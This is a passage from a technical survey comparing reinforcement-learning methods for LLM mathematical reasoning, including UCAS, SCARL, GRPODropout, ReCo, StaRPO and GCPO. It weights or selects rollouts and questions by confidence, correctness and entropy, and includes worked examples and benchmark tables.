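where σ is the standard deviation of the totals and τ is a temperature, normally 5. A higher temperature makes the shares more equal. The next step measures how far each share lies from the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. The gap is therefore 1 − p_i for a correct rollout and p_i for a wrong one.

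The last step divides each gap by the average gap in its class, either the group's correct rollouts or its wrong ones. The weights in each class then average 1, so the total upward push and the total downward push are the same as under GRPO.

Both methods can be applied to the earlier example of eight rollouts, two correct and six wrong. Standardising the total log-probabilities gives 1.73 for the two rollouts at −20 and −0.58 for the six at −60. UCAS's own score uses the whole next-token distribution, so its weights for real rollouts would differ. In SCARL, the confident rollouts each get a share of 0.173 and the uncertain ones 0.109. The gaps for the two correct rollouts, one confident and one uncertain, are 0.827 and 0.891. Dividing these by their average of 0.859 gives weights of 0.96 and 1.04.

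| Case | GRPO advantage | UCAS weight | SCARL weight | UCAS advantage | SCARL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| Correct and uncertain | 1.73 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| Wrong and confident | −0.58 | 1.41 | 1.45 | −0.82 | −0.83 |
| Wrong and uncertain | −0.58 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.51 | −0.53 |

The UCAS columns show its response stage at α = 0.2. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 5.8 under GRPO, 4.2 under SCARL and 2.3 under UCAS. It remains positive under SCARL and UCAS, so entropy should still fall in this example, but more slowly than under GRPO.

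UCAS changes the weights of correct and wrong rollouts by similar proportions, while SCARL mainly changes the weights of wrong ones. With eight rollouts, each share is close to 1/8, so the gap is near 1/8 for a wrong rollout and near 7/8 for a correct one. A small change in the share therefore changes a wrong rollout's gap by a much larger proportion. At τ = 5, SCARL can change a correct rollout's weight by at most about 10%, but it can increase a wrong rollout's weight by more than 60%.

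SCARL also gives no extra weight to a single correct answer to a hard question, however unlikely that answer was, because a rollout that is the only member of its class always gets a weight of 1.

### Results for UCAS and SCARL

Xie and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the harder problems in MATH and compared UCAS with DAPO on five mathematics tests. The models answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

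| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.2 | 35.1 |
| DAPO | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| DAPO + response stage | 44.7 | 54.6 |
| DAPO + token stage | 45.1 | 52.7 |
| DAPO + both stages (UCAS) | 47.3 | 56.7 |

UCAS outperformed DAPO by 6.1 points on the smaller model and 6.2 on the larger one. Over four training runs of the larger model, UCAS averaged 54.7% and DAPO 48.2%, so the gain doesn't depend on one favourable run. UCAS also raised pass@64 on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 88.0% for the untrained model to 93.6%, while DAPO reached 89.5%.

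The token stage alone gained 3.9 and 2.2 points, which is surprising because it changes advantages by no more than 0.01. Small penalties can add up because they apply to high-logit tokens in every rollout, but some of the gain may be chance. The response stage gained 3.5 and 4.1 points, but it both boosts uncertain successes and penalises confident errors, so these results don't show which of the two helped.

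Raising α, the strength of the weighting, from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.4% to 78.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that strong confidence weighting starts to overwhelm the correctness signal. UCAS also scored below plain GRPO in the comparison by Ke and colleagues.

Ke and colleagues trained their models for 150 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per question. They then sampled 32 answers to each question in five mathematics tests. Adding SCARL to DAPO raised the average pass@32 of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 67.1% to 69.5%. This combination also had the highest average accuracy of the nine methods compared, so the wider coverage did not lower accuracy on single answers.

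They then added SCARL to four algorithms on each of four models. Pass@32 rose in 14 of the 16 pairings, and the average change was +1.0 point. It fell by 0.2 points in the other two, both of which used SAPO. SAPO is a GRPO variant that already scales updates smoothly instead of clipping them. The largest gains came with DAPO.

SCARL also kept entropy higher, but sometimes only slightly. Under DAPO on the four-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 1.02 over the last ten steps with SCARL and 0.50 without it. Under GRPO, it was 0.050 with SCARL and 0.035 without it, so entropy collapsed either way, but SCARL still improved pass@32 by 1.4 points. Higher entropy late in training therefore can't be the only reason for SCARL's gains.

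### Which part of SCARL matters

Ke and colleagues changed SCARL one part at a time on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The base algorithm was GSPO, a GRPO variant that computes one probability ratio for a whole rollout instead of one per token.

| Version | Pass@32 | Change from GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO alone | 56.4 | |
| Full SCARL | 57.1 | +0.7 |
| Without class normalisation | 47.0 | −9.4 |
| Without the outcome target | 56.6 | +0.2 |
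| With mean log-probability | 55.3 | −1.1 |

Removing the class normalisation lowered the score almost to the untrained model's 46.6%. The raw gaps are about seven times as large for correct rollouts as for wrong ones. Without the normalisation, the upward pushes in the example group would total 2.98 and the downward pushes 0.41, compared with 3.46 each under GRPO. This drop in score shows that a weighting method has to keep rewards and penalties in balance, but it provides little evidence about confidence itself.

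The version without the outcome target uses the gap 1 − p_i for every rollout, correct or wrong. In the example, the correct rollouts keep their weights of 0.96 and 1.04, while the confident error drops from 1.45 to 0.94 and each uncertain error rises from 0.91 to 1.01. This version therefore keeps SCARL's whole boost for surprising successes but removes its extra penalty for confident errors. Since this version lost nearly all of the gain, the full method's benefit probably comes mostly from the penalty, which would make SCARL closer to ACE than its design suggests.

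Ke and colleagues argue that SCARL does worse with the mean log-probability because a long response that wanders towards its answer scores as high on the mean as a short one that commits to it. The result could also mean that SCARL's benefit comes partly from how it treats length. The total log-probability makes long rollouts look uncertain, so SCARL would tend to reinforce longer successes and penalise shorter errors.

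The smaller differences in the table may be chance. Raising the temperature τ brings all the weights closer to 1, so SCARL should behave more like plain GSPO at τ = 10 than at τ = 5. Yet at τ = 10 it scored 54.7%, 1.7 points below plain GSPO and 2.4 below the default. If nearly identical methods can differ by that much, only the loss from removing class normalisation is clearly larger than the noise.

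### Dropping confident successes

Instead of boosting uncertain successes, a trainer can remove confident ones. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, estimate how much each rollout in a group of G contributes to the change in entropy:

h = A · (s − s̄) / G

where s is the rollout's negative log-probability and s̄ is the group's average. The values are negative for confident successes and improbable errors, the rollouts that sharpen the policy.

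In the example group, the confident success has h = −6.5 and each uncertain error has h = −0.7. The uncertain success and the confident error have h = +2.2 each. The total is −5.8. The method removes the rollouts with the most negative values until the total is no longer below zero. Here it removes only the confident success, which leaves a total of +0.7.

The method puts back any wrong rollouts it has removed. Deng and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of gradient updates, a likely success reduces entropy more than an unlikely error with the same h does.

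After a success is removed, the group's remaining advantages no longer sum to zero. In the example they sum to −1.73, so the update would mostly make answers less likely. The method corrects this by subtracting a weighted average of the remaining advantages, giving more weight to rollouts with higher log-probability per token. If all eight rollouts had 200 tokens, the uncertain success would end with an advantage of 1.99 and each error with −0.32. Without this correction, training collapsed, and the average accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model fell from 65.9% to 16.0%.

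Deng and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on seven sets of mathematics questions and three on general knowledge and reasoning. Their method raised average accuracy over GRPO by 0.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.8 for the four-billion one and 1.0 for the eight-billion one. In the four-billion-parameter run, it removed about one rollout in eight from groups with mixed results. This suggests that some correct rollouts were unnecessary, and training on them may even have done harm.

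The case for removing confident successes is less clear. When the researchers removed only improbable errors while training the four-billion-parameter model, it scored 65.3%, compared with 65.9% for the standard method and 63.0% for GRPO, so most of the gain over GRPO didn't depend on removing successes. KL-Cov, an earlier method that restrains the tokens most responsible for entropy loss, also scored slightly higher on the two larger models.

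### Giving likely rollouts less weight

In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) observe that GRPO reinforces likely solutions more because the policy samples them more often. They propose dividing each rollout's weight by its expected number of copies in the group, G · π(y | x). In the earlier example with two correct solutions, this would offset the fourfold difference in sampling.

The exact formula does not work for long texts. A group of eight would contain on average about 0.00000002 copies of the rollout with log-probability −20, and the weights for the rollouts at −20 and −60 would differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Park and colleagues therefore replace the probability of the whole text with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the weight equals the rollout's perplexity divided by G. With 200 tokens per rollout, the perplexities in the example are 1.11 and 1.35, so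 the uncertain rollout gets 22% more weight than the confident one. This mildly favors uncertain text but does not correct for repeated sampling.

ReCo applies the same weight to correct and wrong rollouts, so it penalises confident errors less than uncertain ones. UCAS and SCARL do the opposite.

ReCo also changes how strongly the trainer reinforces a token after its probability has moved. GRPO multiplies the token's gradient by the ratio of its new probability p to its old one, whereas ReCo uses the ratio of the new p(1 − p) to the old one. If a token has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, GRPO's ratio is 1.06 and ReCo's is 0.53, so ReCo reinforces a nearly certain token much less. Both ratios are 1 at the first update on each batch.

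The researchers trained three models on MATH. The table shows average pass@64 on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

At small k, ReCo and GRPO scored about the same. For the Llama model, ReCo mainly limited the damage from training. With the smallest model, using only the rollout weight gave 68.1% and using only the new token ratio gave 67.7%, so each accounts for much of the gain.

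UCAS and ReCo both raise the weight of uncertain successes relative to confident ones, and both improved on their baselines despite treating errors in opposite ways. Heavier penalties on confident errors therefore can't explain the result for the rollout weight, which makes it better evidence for boosting uncertain successes than SCARL's results are.

However, ReCo's results have another possible explanation. Dividing by G makes the reward part of the update several times smaller, while the penalty for drifting from the untrained model keeps its usual coefficient. This gives the penalty more weight relative to the reward, which could also help preserve the untrained model's range of solutions.

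### The boost also reaches lucky answers

The uncertain success in the example could be a rare valid solution or a guess. It receives half of the group's upward push under GRPO, 52% with SCARL, 55% with ReCo's rollout weight, 61% with UCAS's response stage, and 100% with GRPODropout, which removes the confident success. If the confident success is a sound derivation and the uncertain one is a guess, GRPODropout reinforces only the guess.

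The UCAS formula depends only on the verifier's verdict and on confidence scores, which don't separate guesses from rare valid solutions. This contradicts Xie and colleagues' claim that UCAS "distinguishes between productive exploration and blind guessing".

None of the four papers tests the objection directly. A direct test would check the reasoning of the uncertain successes, then compare a run that boosts all of them with one that boosts only the sound ones. Xie and colleagues do show one problem where the baseline fails in a DAPO-like way by overlooking that the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, while the UCAS model uses this fact. But one selected solution doesn't show how the method affects reasoning in general.

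UCAS improved single-answer accuracy on free-form mathematics tests, where guessing rarely succeeds. This gives some indirect reassurance, since the method's benefits outweighed any harm from boosting lucky answers in those runs.

Gains in pass@k are less reassuring because more varied guessing can also produce them. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. With the Qwen models, ReCo beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.9 points on the two AIME tests, a gain small enough that more varied guessing could account for part of it.

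The most relevant measurement comes from Deng and colleagues, who sampled 32 answers per question on four competition tests. GRPODropout raised the four-billion-parameter model's pass@32 from 63.5% to 75.2%. On hard questions, where every method compared had fewer than eight correct answers, the average number of different wrong answers fell from 7.6 under GRPO to 4.2 under GRPODropout. Scattered guessing should have raised that number, so it is unlikely to explain the gain, although the number would also fall if there were fewer wrong responses. They also used summaries written by another language model to measure how much the reasoning varied, but did not check whether the reasoning was valid.

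One example in *ReCo* shows how a lucky answer can be counted as diversity. In a triangle ABC, the side BC has length 8 and the line from A to its midpoint has length 5. The task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of AB² + AC². The sum is always 82, so the answer is 0. All eight GRPO rollouts use the same theorem to show this, while the ReCo rollouts use three approaches. One of these places A directly above the midpoint of BC and calculates 82 for that triangle alone, which doesn't establish that every other triangle gives the same sum, as an answer of 0 requires. The verifier accepts the solution, and Park and colleagues count it as a distinct method, though they note the symmetric placement.

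## Should training favour samples where confidence and correctness agree?

Some methods favour the opposite kind of sample from UCAS and SCARL. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, train on questions where the policy is confident in its correct answers and uncertain of its wrong ones. They argue that correct but uncertain answers produce very large gradients, which destabilise training. Models trained on 30% of each batch scored about as well as models trained on all of it. However, the selection score also favours questions of medium difficulty, so agreement between confidence and correctness may not fully explain this result.

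### The gradient of a surprising success

The push on each token's raw score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. If two correct rollouts have equal advantages, but every token has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other, the push is seven times as large in the uncertain rollout. Yi and colleagues tracked gradient sizes during training and found extreme values for correct answers with high perplexity, and steadier gradients when confidence and correctness agreed.

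Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove a similar relationship for every layer of the network. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and updated it on different groups of tokens. Updating only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating those likely tokens directly did. A normal update should make tokens in rewarded answers more likely, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of those with probabilities above 0.75. Giving unlikely tokens less weight improved a three-billion-parameter model's puzzle performance by 35.9% over GRPO.

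A large gradient isn't necessarily harmful, though. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that unlikely tokens supply most of the total gradient, and that excluding them from training makes the model worse. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) protects unlikely tokens but uses a threshold to exclude noise. Training became unstable without the threshold.

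Entropy may help tell useful tokens from noise. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026), earlier studies traced instability mainly to low-probability tokens at low-entropy positions. A token sampled with a probability of 0.02 is probably a mistake if the policy gave another token nearly all the probability, but it is normal at a position with 50 equally good options. A rollout's perplexity doesn't distinguish between these cases.

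The number of updates per batch also matters. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares two successful methods, one that favours likely tokens and one that trains only on high-entropy tokens, which are often unlikely. The first made two updates per batch and the second made 16. As updates accumulate, the probabilities of unlikely tokens drift furthest from their original values, so clipping removes more of their gradients. The dominant tokens therefore shift from unlikely to likely ones as the number of updates increases.

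### Uncertainty consistency

Yi and colleagues began with active learning, a way of trying to choose the most informative questions for people to label. In a pilot, they trained a half-billion-parameter model on 10% of the MATH training set, with five runs per method. Choosing the questions with the highest perplexity gave 30.8% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for a random choice and 33.2% for the full set. Choosing questions that covered a wide range of topics, or asking a language model which were informative, did no better.

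They concluded that uncertainty is useful only in combination with correctness. Their offline method samples many responses to each question before training and computes the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation when one variable has only two values:

r = (U₁ − U₀) / s · √(K₁K₀ / K²)

Here U₁ and U₀ are the mean perplexities of the correct and wrong responses, s is the standard deviation of all the perplexities, and K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses out of K. If every correct response has a perplexity of 1.11 and every wrong one has 3.33, r is −1, and swapping the two values makes it +1. The trainer keeps the questions with the lowest r.

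During training, groups are too small for a reliable correlation and the policy keeps changing. The online method therefore scores each question in a batch by

score = (1/K) · (Σ A/U over correct rollouts + γ · Σ A/U over wrong rollouts)

where A is the advantage, U is the perplexity under the current policy, and γ sets how much the wrong rollouts count. The trainer updates only on the 30% of questions with the highest scores.

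Dividing by perplexity multiplies each advantage by the geometric mean of the rollout's token probabilities. In the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73. If its mean token probability is 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11 and it contributes 1.56 to the sum. If the mean is 0.3, its perplexity is 3.33 and it contributes 0.52.

The value of γ changes what the score measures:

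| Group of eight | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct at 0.9, six wrong at 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Two correct at 0.3, six wrong at 0.9 | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| One correct at 0.9, seven wrong at 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Four correct and four wrong, all at 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

At γ = 1, the balanced group in the last row scores zero because the policy is equally confident in correct and wrong answers. At γ = 0.1, the same group scores higher than the group with one confident success. The lower setting therefore favours questions that the policy solves about half the time, even if its confidence is uninformative. Yi and colleagues got their best results at γ = 0.1. Larger values still beat random selection but fell short of full-data training. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from selecting for difficulty.

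### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem states that the offline correlation and the online score have a negative covariance, which would make a high score a substitute for a low r. But the proof treats the perplexities of all responses as independent draws from the same distribution, with the advantages fixed. This assumption rules out any systematic difference in perplexity between correct and wrong responses, which is what the method is meant to detect. The proof also drops the standard deviation s because it is positive, even though s varies with the perplexities.

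The measured correlation is better evidence. It was negative for all six combinations of model and dataset. However, it was measured with 64 responses per question and γ = 1, while training used eight responses and worked best at γ = 0.1.

The second theorem concerns how much one update reduces the total perplexity of a question's responses. It assumes that the perplexity gradients of different responses are orthogonal, so that training on one response has no first-order effect on the perplexity of another. It also assumes that the size of every gradient lies between two limits, m and M. For a small step of size η, the proof then gives

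reduction in total perplexity ≥ η · m² · score, with γ = M²/m²

Choosing the highest score therefore maximises a guaranteed minimum reduction, which is weaker than maximising the reduction itself, as the theorem states. Because M is larger than m, the guarantee requires γ to be above 1, so it does not cover the best-performing value of 0.1.

To support the orthogonality assumption, Yi and colleagues compared the gradients of eight responses that a half-billion-parameter model gave to one question, and found similarities close to zero. But small similarities can add up. If every pair of eight equally large gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.1, each response's effect on the total would be 70% larger than the theorem assumes. This would change the ranking of questions if gradients were more similar for some questions than for others.

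Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem implies nothing about accuracy. Total perplexity includes the perplexity of wrong responses, and reducing it makes the policy more certain, which can also happen during entropy collapse.

### Matching full-data training

Yi and colleagues trained three models for 50 steps, with 256 questions per batch and eight rollouts per question. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH test set, with one answer per question.

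| Training questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2 | 63.8 | 52.0 |
| Fixed 30%, random | 70.8 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
| Fixed 30%, highest perplexity | 71.0 | 61.6 | 49.8 |
| Fixed 30%, lowest r | 72.1 | 63.3 | 51.5 |
| 30% of each batch, random | 68.2 | 58.8 | 50.6 |
| 30% of each batch, highest perplexity | 72.1 | 62.5 | 51.6 |
| 30% of each batch, highest score | 72.9 | 64.0 | 52.5 |

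The online method came within 0.5 points of full-data training in each case, and within 0.3 points on GSM8K. A single MATH score, based on 5,000 test questions, has a margin of error of more than a point, so these results are effectively ties.

Choosing questions by perplexity alone also worked well online, achieving between half and five-sixths of the gain over random selection. This rule favours uncertain questions whether or not the policy's confidence matches its correctness. It probably works partly because uncertain questions more often have both correct and wrong rollouts, while random selection includes many groups with uniform rewards, which provide no training signal. The consistency score is zero for these groups, so some of its advantage over random selection probably has the same cause.

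The best evidence for favouring agreement comes from an offline test on the seven-billion-parameter model. On both datasets, training on the 30% of questions with the lowest r beat training on the 30% with the highest r, where correct answers were the more uncertain ones. Training on the highest-r questions also did worse than training on a random selection.

Some of those questions may have had wrong reference answers. If the policy confidently gives the right answer and the verifier rejects it, the question gets a high r. Lucky guesses can also raise r. The test therefore shows that questions with a high r were less useful for training, but not that large gradients were the reason.

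### Updates saved, but not labels

The online version of Yi and colleagues' method doesn't save labels, although they present the method as a way to reduce annotation costs. The verifier has to mark every rollout in the batch before the advantages can be computed, including rollouts for questions the trainer then drops. Over 50 steps, the trainer draws 12,800 questions from a training set of 7,500, so it needs reference answers for most of the set.

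Selection saves computation in the updates, which use about 77 questions per step instead of 256. This helps when updates are the bottleneck, which *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* describes as common. It doesn't reduce sampling, because the policy generates all the rollouts before selection. The "30%" applies to each batch, so over the whole run the updates could use up to 3,840 different questions, about half of the training set.

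The offline version also needs the answer to every question, because computing r means comparing correct responses with wrong ones. It requires more sampling as well. With 64 responses per question, selection uses 480,000 responses, while the 50 training steps use 102,400.

The perplexity rule could reduce the need for labels because it chooses questions without reference answers. When used online, it trailed the consistency score by 0.8 to 1.5 points on MATH.

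### Rewarding smooth reasoning

Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *StaRPO*, reward what they call stable reasoning. They mean that a single solution progresses smoothly, not that the policy would reach the same result again. Their method divides a rollout into steps and represents each step by the average of the model's internal activations, a vector h. It adds two terms to the correctness reward:

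- Autocorrelation is the average cosine similarity between consecutive changes in h. It is high when the reasoning keeps moving in a similar direction.
- Path efficiency is the distance from the first h to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. It is near 1 for a direct path and near 0 for a loop.

If h moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), autocorrelation is 0 and path efficiency is 0.71. If the second step returns to (0, 0) instead, autocorrelation is −1 and path efficiency is 0.

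On four sets of mathematics and science questions, StaRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.1% under GRPO to 45.3%, and the share of solutions with no detected logical errors from 38.7% to 44.9%. For a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.7% and the error-free share from 53.1% to 57.4%. The error-free share rose more than accuracy for both models, which suggests that fewer correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

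StaRPO rewards stability in wrong answers as well as correct ones, so it favours stability in general rather than agreement between stability and correctness. If all eight rollouts are wrong, and the added reward is 0.31 for four of them and 0.29 for the others, GRPO standardises these values to advantages of +1 and −1. The four more stable wrong answers then get as much reinforcement as correct answers would in a group where half the answers were correct.

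### Rewarding justified confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state the probability p that its answer is right. The reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the model states p = q.

For a group with two correct and two wrong rollouts, the rewards and standardised advantages could be:

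| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.43 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Ordinary GRPO would give advantages of 1 and −1. This reward penalises confident errors more than uncertain ones, as UCAS does, but it reinforces confident successes more than uncertain ones, whereas UCAS does the opposite.

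Guo and colleagues analyse the effect by assuming that one update multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(ηr) and then rescales. Here r is the rollout's reward and η is a step size. Confident successes then gain probability relative to tentative ones, and confident errors lose it. In this model, no rollout's probability can reach zero and no new kind of solution can appear. They describe the analysis as a local approximation, not an account of a full GRPO run.

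In tests on factual questions, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The main effect was therefore on stated confidence. A model can improve its reward by changing the number it states without changing its reasoning, which isn't possible when confidence comes from the token probabilities of the reasoning.

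### Masking unstable tokens

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, drop individual tokens rather than questions. For each token, their method, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), estimates how much an update based on that token alone would change the expected reward, taking curvature into account, and how far it would shift the policy. If either estimate falls outside set limits, CAPO leaves the token out. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses only the model's last layer.

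In a simplified case with two candidate tokens and a plain gradient step, the predicted policy shift is proportional to A²(1 − p)⁴, where p is the sampled token's probability. For the same A, the shift is about 2,400 times as large at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.9. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps, so the real ratio will differ, but the limit on policy shifts should still affect mostly unlikely tokens.

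Melo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH with a learning rate five times as high as usual and batches one-twelfth the size. GRPO and two other methods collapsed, ending well below the untrained model, but CAPO remained stable. It needed one-thirtieth as many rollouts as GRPO with standard settings to do as well on MATH, and one-ninth as many to do as well on a set of eight benchmarks. Much of this gain comes from the higher learning rate and smaller batches, which also made the other methods learn faster before they collapsed.

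Training was stable when CAPO masked at most about 8% of tokens early on and less than 2% later. This supports the argument that a few samples with large effects can destabilise training, at least under aggressive settings. It also weakens the case for dropping whole questions or rollouts.

### How the opposed rules fit together

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, compared two opposite weightings. They multiplied each rollout's advantage by either 1 − αw, which favours confident rollouts, or 1 + αw, which favours uncertain ones, where w is the rollout's log-perplexity, standardised within the group. Favouring confident rollouts gave better accuracy on two AIME tests. Favouring uncertain ones raised entropy, and about 7% of responses had problems such as garbled text or mixed languages, compared with 3%.

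Favouring confident rollouts also raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 44.2% with GRPO to 46.0%, and from 51.6% to 54.2% with a second model. But α was only 0.01, so a rollout one standard deviation from the average gained or lost 1% of its weight. Mean response length still rose from 969 to 1,841 tokens with the first model. Either tiny changes in weight build up over training or results vary a lot between runs.

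This experiment applied the same factor to correct and wrong rollouts, so it doesn't directly test UCAS or SCARL. The published rules cover all four combinations:

| Method | Correct answers with more influence | Wrong answers with more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty consistency | Confident | Uncertain |
| Deng and colleagues' perplexity weighting, stated-confidence reward | Confident | Confident |
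| UCAS, SCARL | Uncertain | Confident |
| ReCo's rollout weight | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Each of these methods improved on at least one baseline, but the experiments differed in ways that make some of the conflict less direct.

Uncertainty consistency selects whole questions without changing the weights within each group, while UCAS and SCARL change those weights. A trainer could keep a question because its successes are mostly confident and then give more weight to the least confident successes. None of these papers tests that combination.

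The data budget also differs, because Yi and colleagues look for the most useful 30% of a batch, whereas UCAS and SCARL reweight every group that contains both correct and incorrect answers. A question can be a poor choice for a limited budget without doing harm in a full batch. The full-data runs included the questions with uncertain successes and scored about as well as the selective runs, so those questions did no measurable harm over 50 steps.

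The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. Yi and colleagues report single-answer accuracy, while much of the support for SCARL and ReCo comes from pass@k. ReCo outperformed GRPO mainly at large k, so its results don't contradict the finding that favouring uncertain rollouts lowered average accuracy. But Xie and colleagues also measured single-answer accuracy, and UCAS improved it by about six points.

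Training length may matter more. Yi and colleagues trained for 50 steps, or 1.7 passes through MATH, while Ke and colleagues trained for 150 steps. In the overtraining experiments on the same training set, pass@256 on the harder tests fell between the fifth and twentieth passes. Yi and colleagues stopped well before then and did not test pass@k, so their results can't show whether favouring confident successes eventually makes the policy lose its rare valid solutions.

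Favouring correct answers the model was confident in may give steadier progress in short runs, while favouring correct answers it was unsure of may preserve a wider range of solutions in longer runs. This is consistent with the results here, but it is an inference, because no experiment compares the two rules on the same model and data over both short and long training.

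## Should whole questions be weighted, skipped or sampled more?

Yi and colleagues' selection rule works on whole questions. Other question-level methods multiply all of a question's advantages by one factor, leave the question out, or give it more rollouts. None of these methods can favour one rollout over another in the same group, so they can't distinguish a lucky answer from a sound one. But they control how much the policy learns from hard questions, which are the most likely source of lucky answers.

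Most of these methods favour questions that the policy solves about half the time, and so reduce the influence of rare successes. Several papers report gains, but a comparison with twelve training runs per method found no gains.

### Smaller updates where answers disagree

SEED-GRPO, from Chen and colleagues, shrinks the update on a question when the sampled answers disagree. They argue that disagreement marks questions beyond the policy's current ability, where large updates risk overfitting to noisy rewards. Each rollout's advantage becomes

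A · f(α · SE / log G)

where A is the reward minus the group's mean, SE is the semantic entropy of the G answers and log G is its maximum. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. By default, f is linear and α is 0.02. Chen and colleagues don't write out the linear function, but if it is f(x) = 1 − x, complete disagreement reduces the advantage by only 2%.

SEED-GRPO trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the harder MATH problems, with eight rollouts per question. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, the same algorithm without the entropy factor. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% and SEED-GRPO averaged 54.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The best SEED-GRPO run reached 56.6%.

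A 2% change in weight is unlikely to have caused a three-point gain. Training length may explain more of it, because the best run took 928 steps and Dr. GRPO took 400. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO scored 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 80.0% for Dr. GRPO, but it solved one fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The average also rose from 52.7% to 56.6% when α went from 0.01 to 0.02, although this changes each weight by at most one percentage point. Differences between runs probably account for much of that increase.

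### What disagreement leaves out

Zhang and colleagues object that shrinking updates on high-entropy questions suppresses some of the most informative ones. Four groups of eight answers illustrate the problem:

| Answers in the group | Semantic entropy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, seven with the same wrong answer | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Four correct, four different wrong answers | 1.39 | 0.25 |
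| One correct, seven different wrong answers | 2.08 | 0.11 |
| Eight different wrong answers | 2.08 | 0 |

An entropy rule scales down the second group more than the first, even though the second group's rewards differ the most. It treats the last two groups the same, even though only one of them produces an update.

Their second objection concerns the variance of the gradient. Let g be a rollout's gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), and sort the rollouts into clusters with the same meaning. The variance of g then splits into two parts:

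variance of g = Σ p_k · (variance within cluster k) + variance between the cluster means

where p_k is the share of cluster k. Semantic entropy depends only on the shares. Suppose, for simplicity, that gradients are single numbers and that two clusters each hold half the rollouts, with a variance of 0.1 inside each. If the cluster means are +1 and −1, the total variance is 1.1. If they are +0.1 and −0.1, it is 0.11. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

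Embedding distances tracked gradient variance better than entropy did in a test by Zhang and colleagues on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and Qasper (questions about research papers). They removed the 20 questions with the largest gradient variance and checked how well each score ranked the rest by variance, this time including the advantages in the gradients. The distances' lead was smaller and less consistent on Qasper, where many different answers earned similarly low rewards.

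In mathematics, the measure that correlated best with gradient variance depended on the benchmark. On MATH, the rank correlation was 0.41 for semantic entropy and about 0.6 for the embedding distances. On OlympiadBench, all three correlations were below 0.2, and semantic entropy's was slightly higher than the others.

Their own method, GCPO, multiplies a question's advantages by two factors:

(1 − a · D²) · (1 + a · R)

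D is one of the two embedding distances, R measures how much the rewards differ, and a is 0.6 / log G, or 0.22 for 16 rollouts. With right-or-wrong rewards, R equals 4p(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate. With 16 rollouts, the second factor therefore raises the advantages by 22% when half succeed but by only 5% when one does.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the cluster-based distance. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the F1 score gives credit for overlapping words.

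| Test | GRPO | With semantic entropy | With GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, accuracy | 66.2 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Qasper, accuracy | 11.6 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
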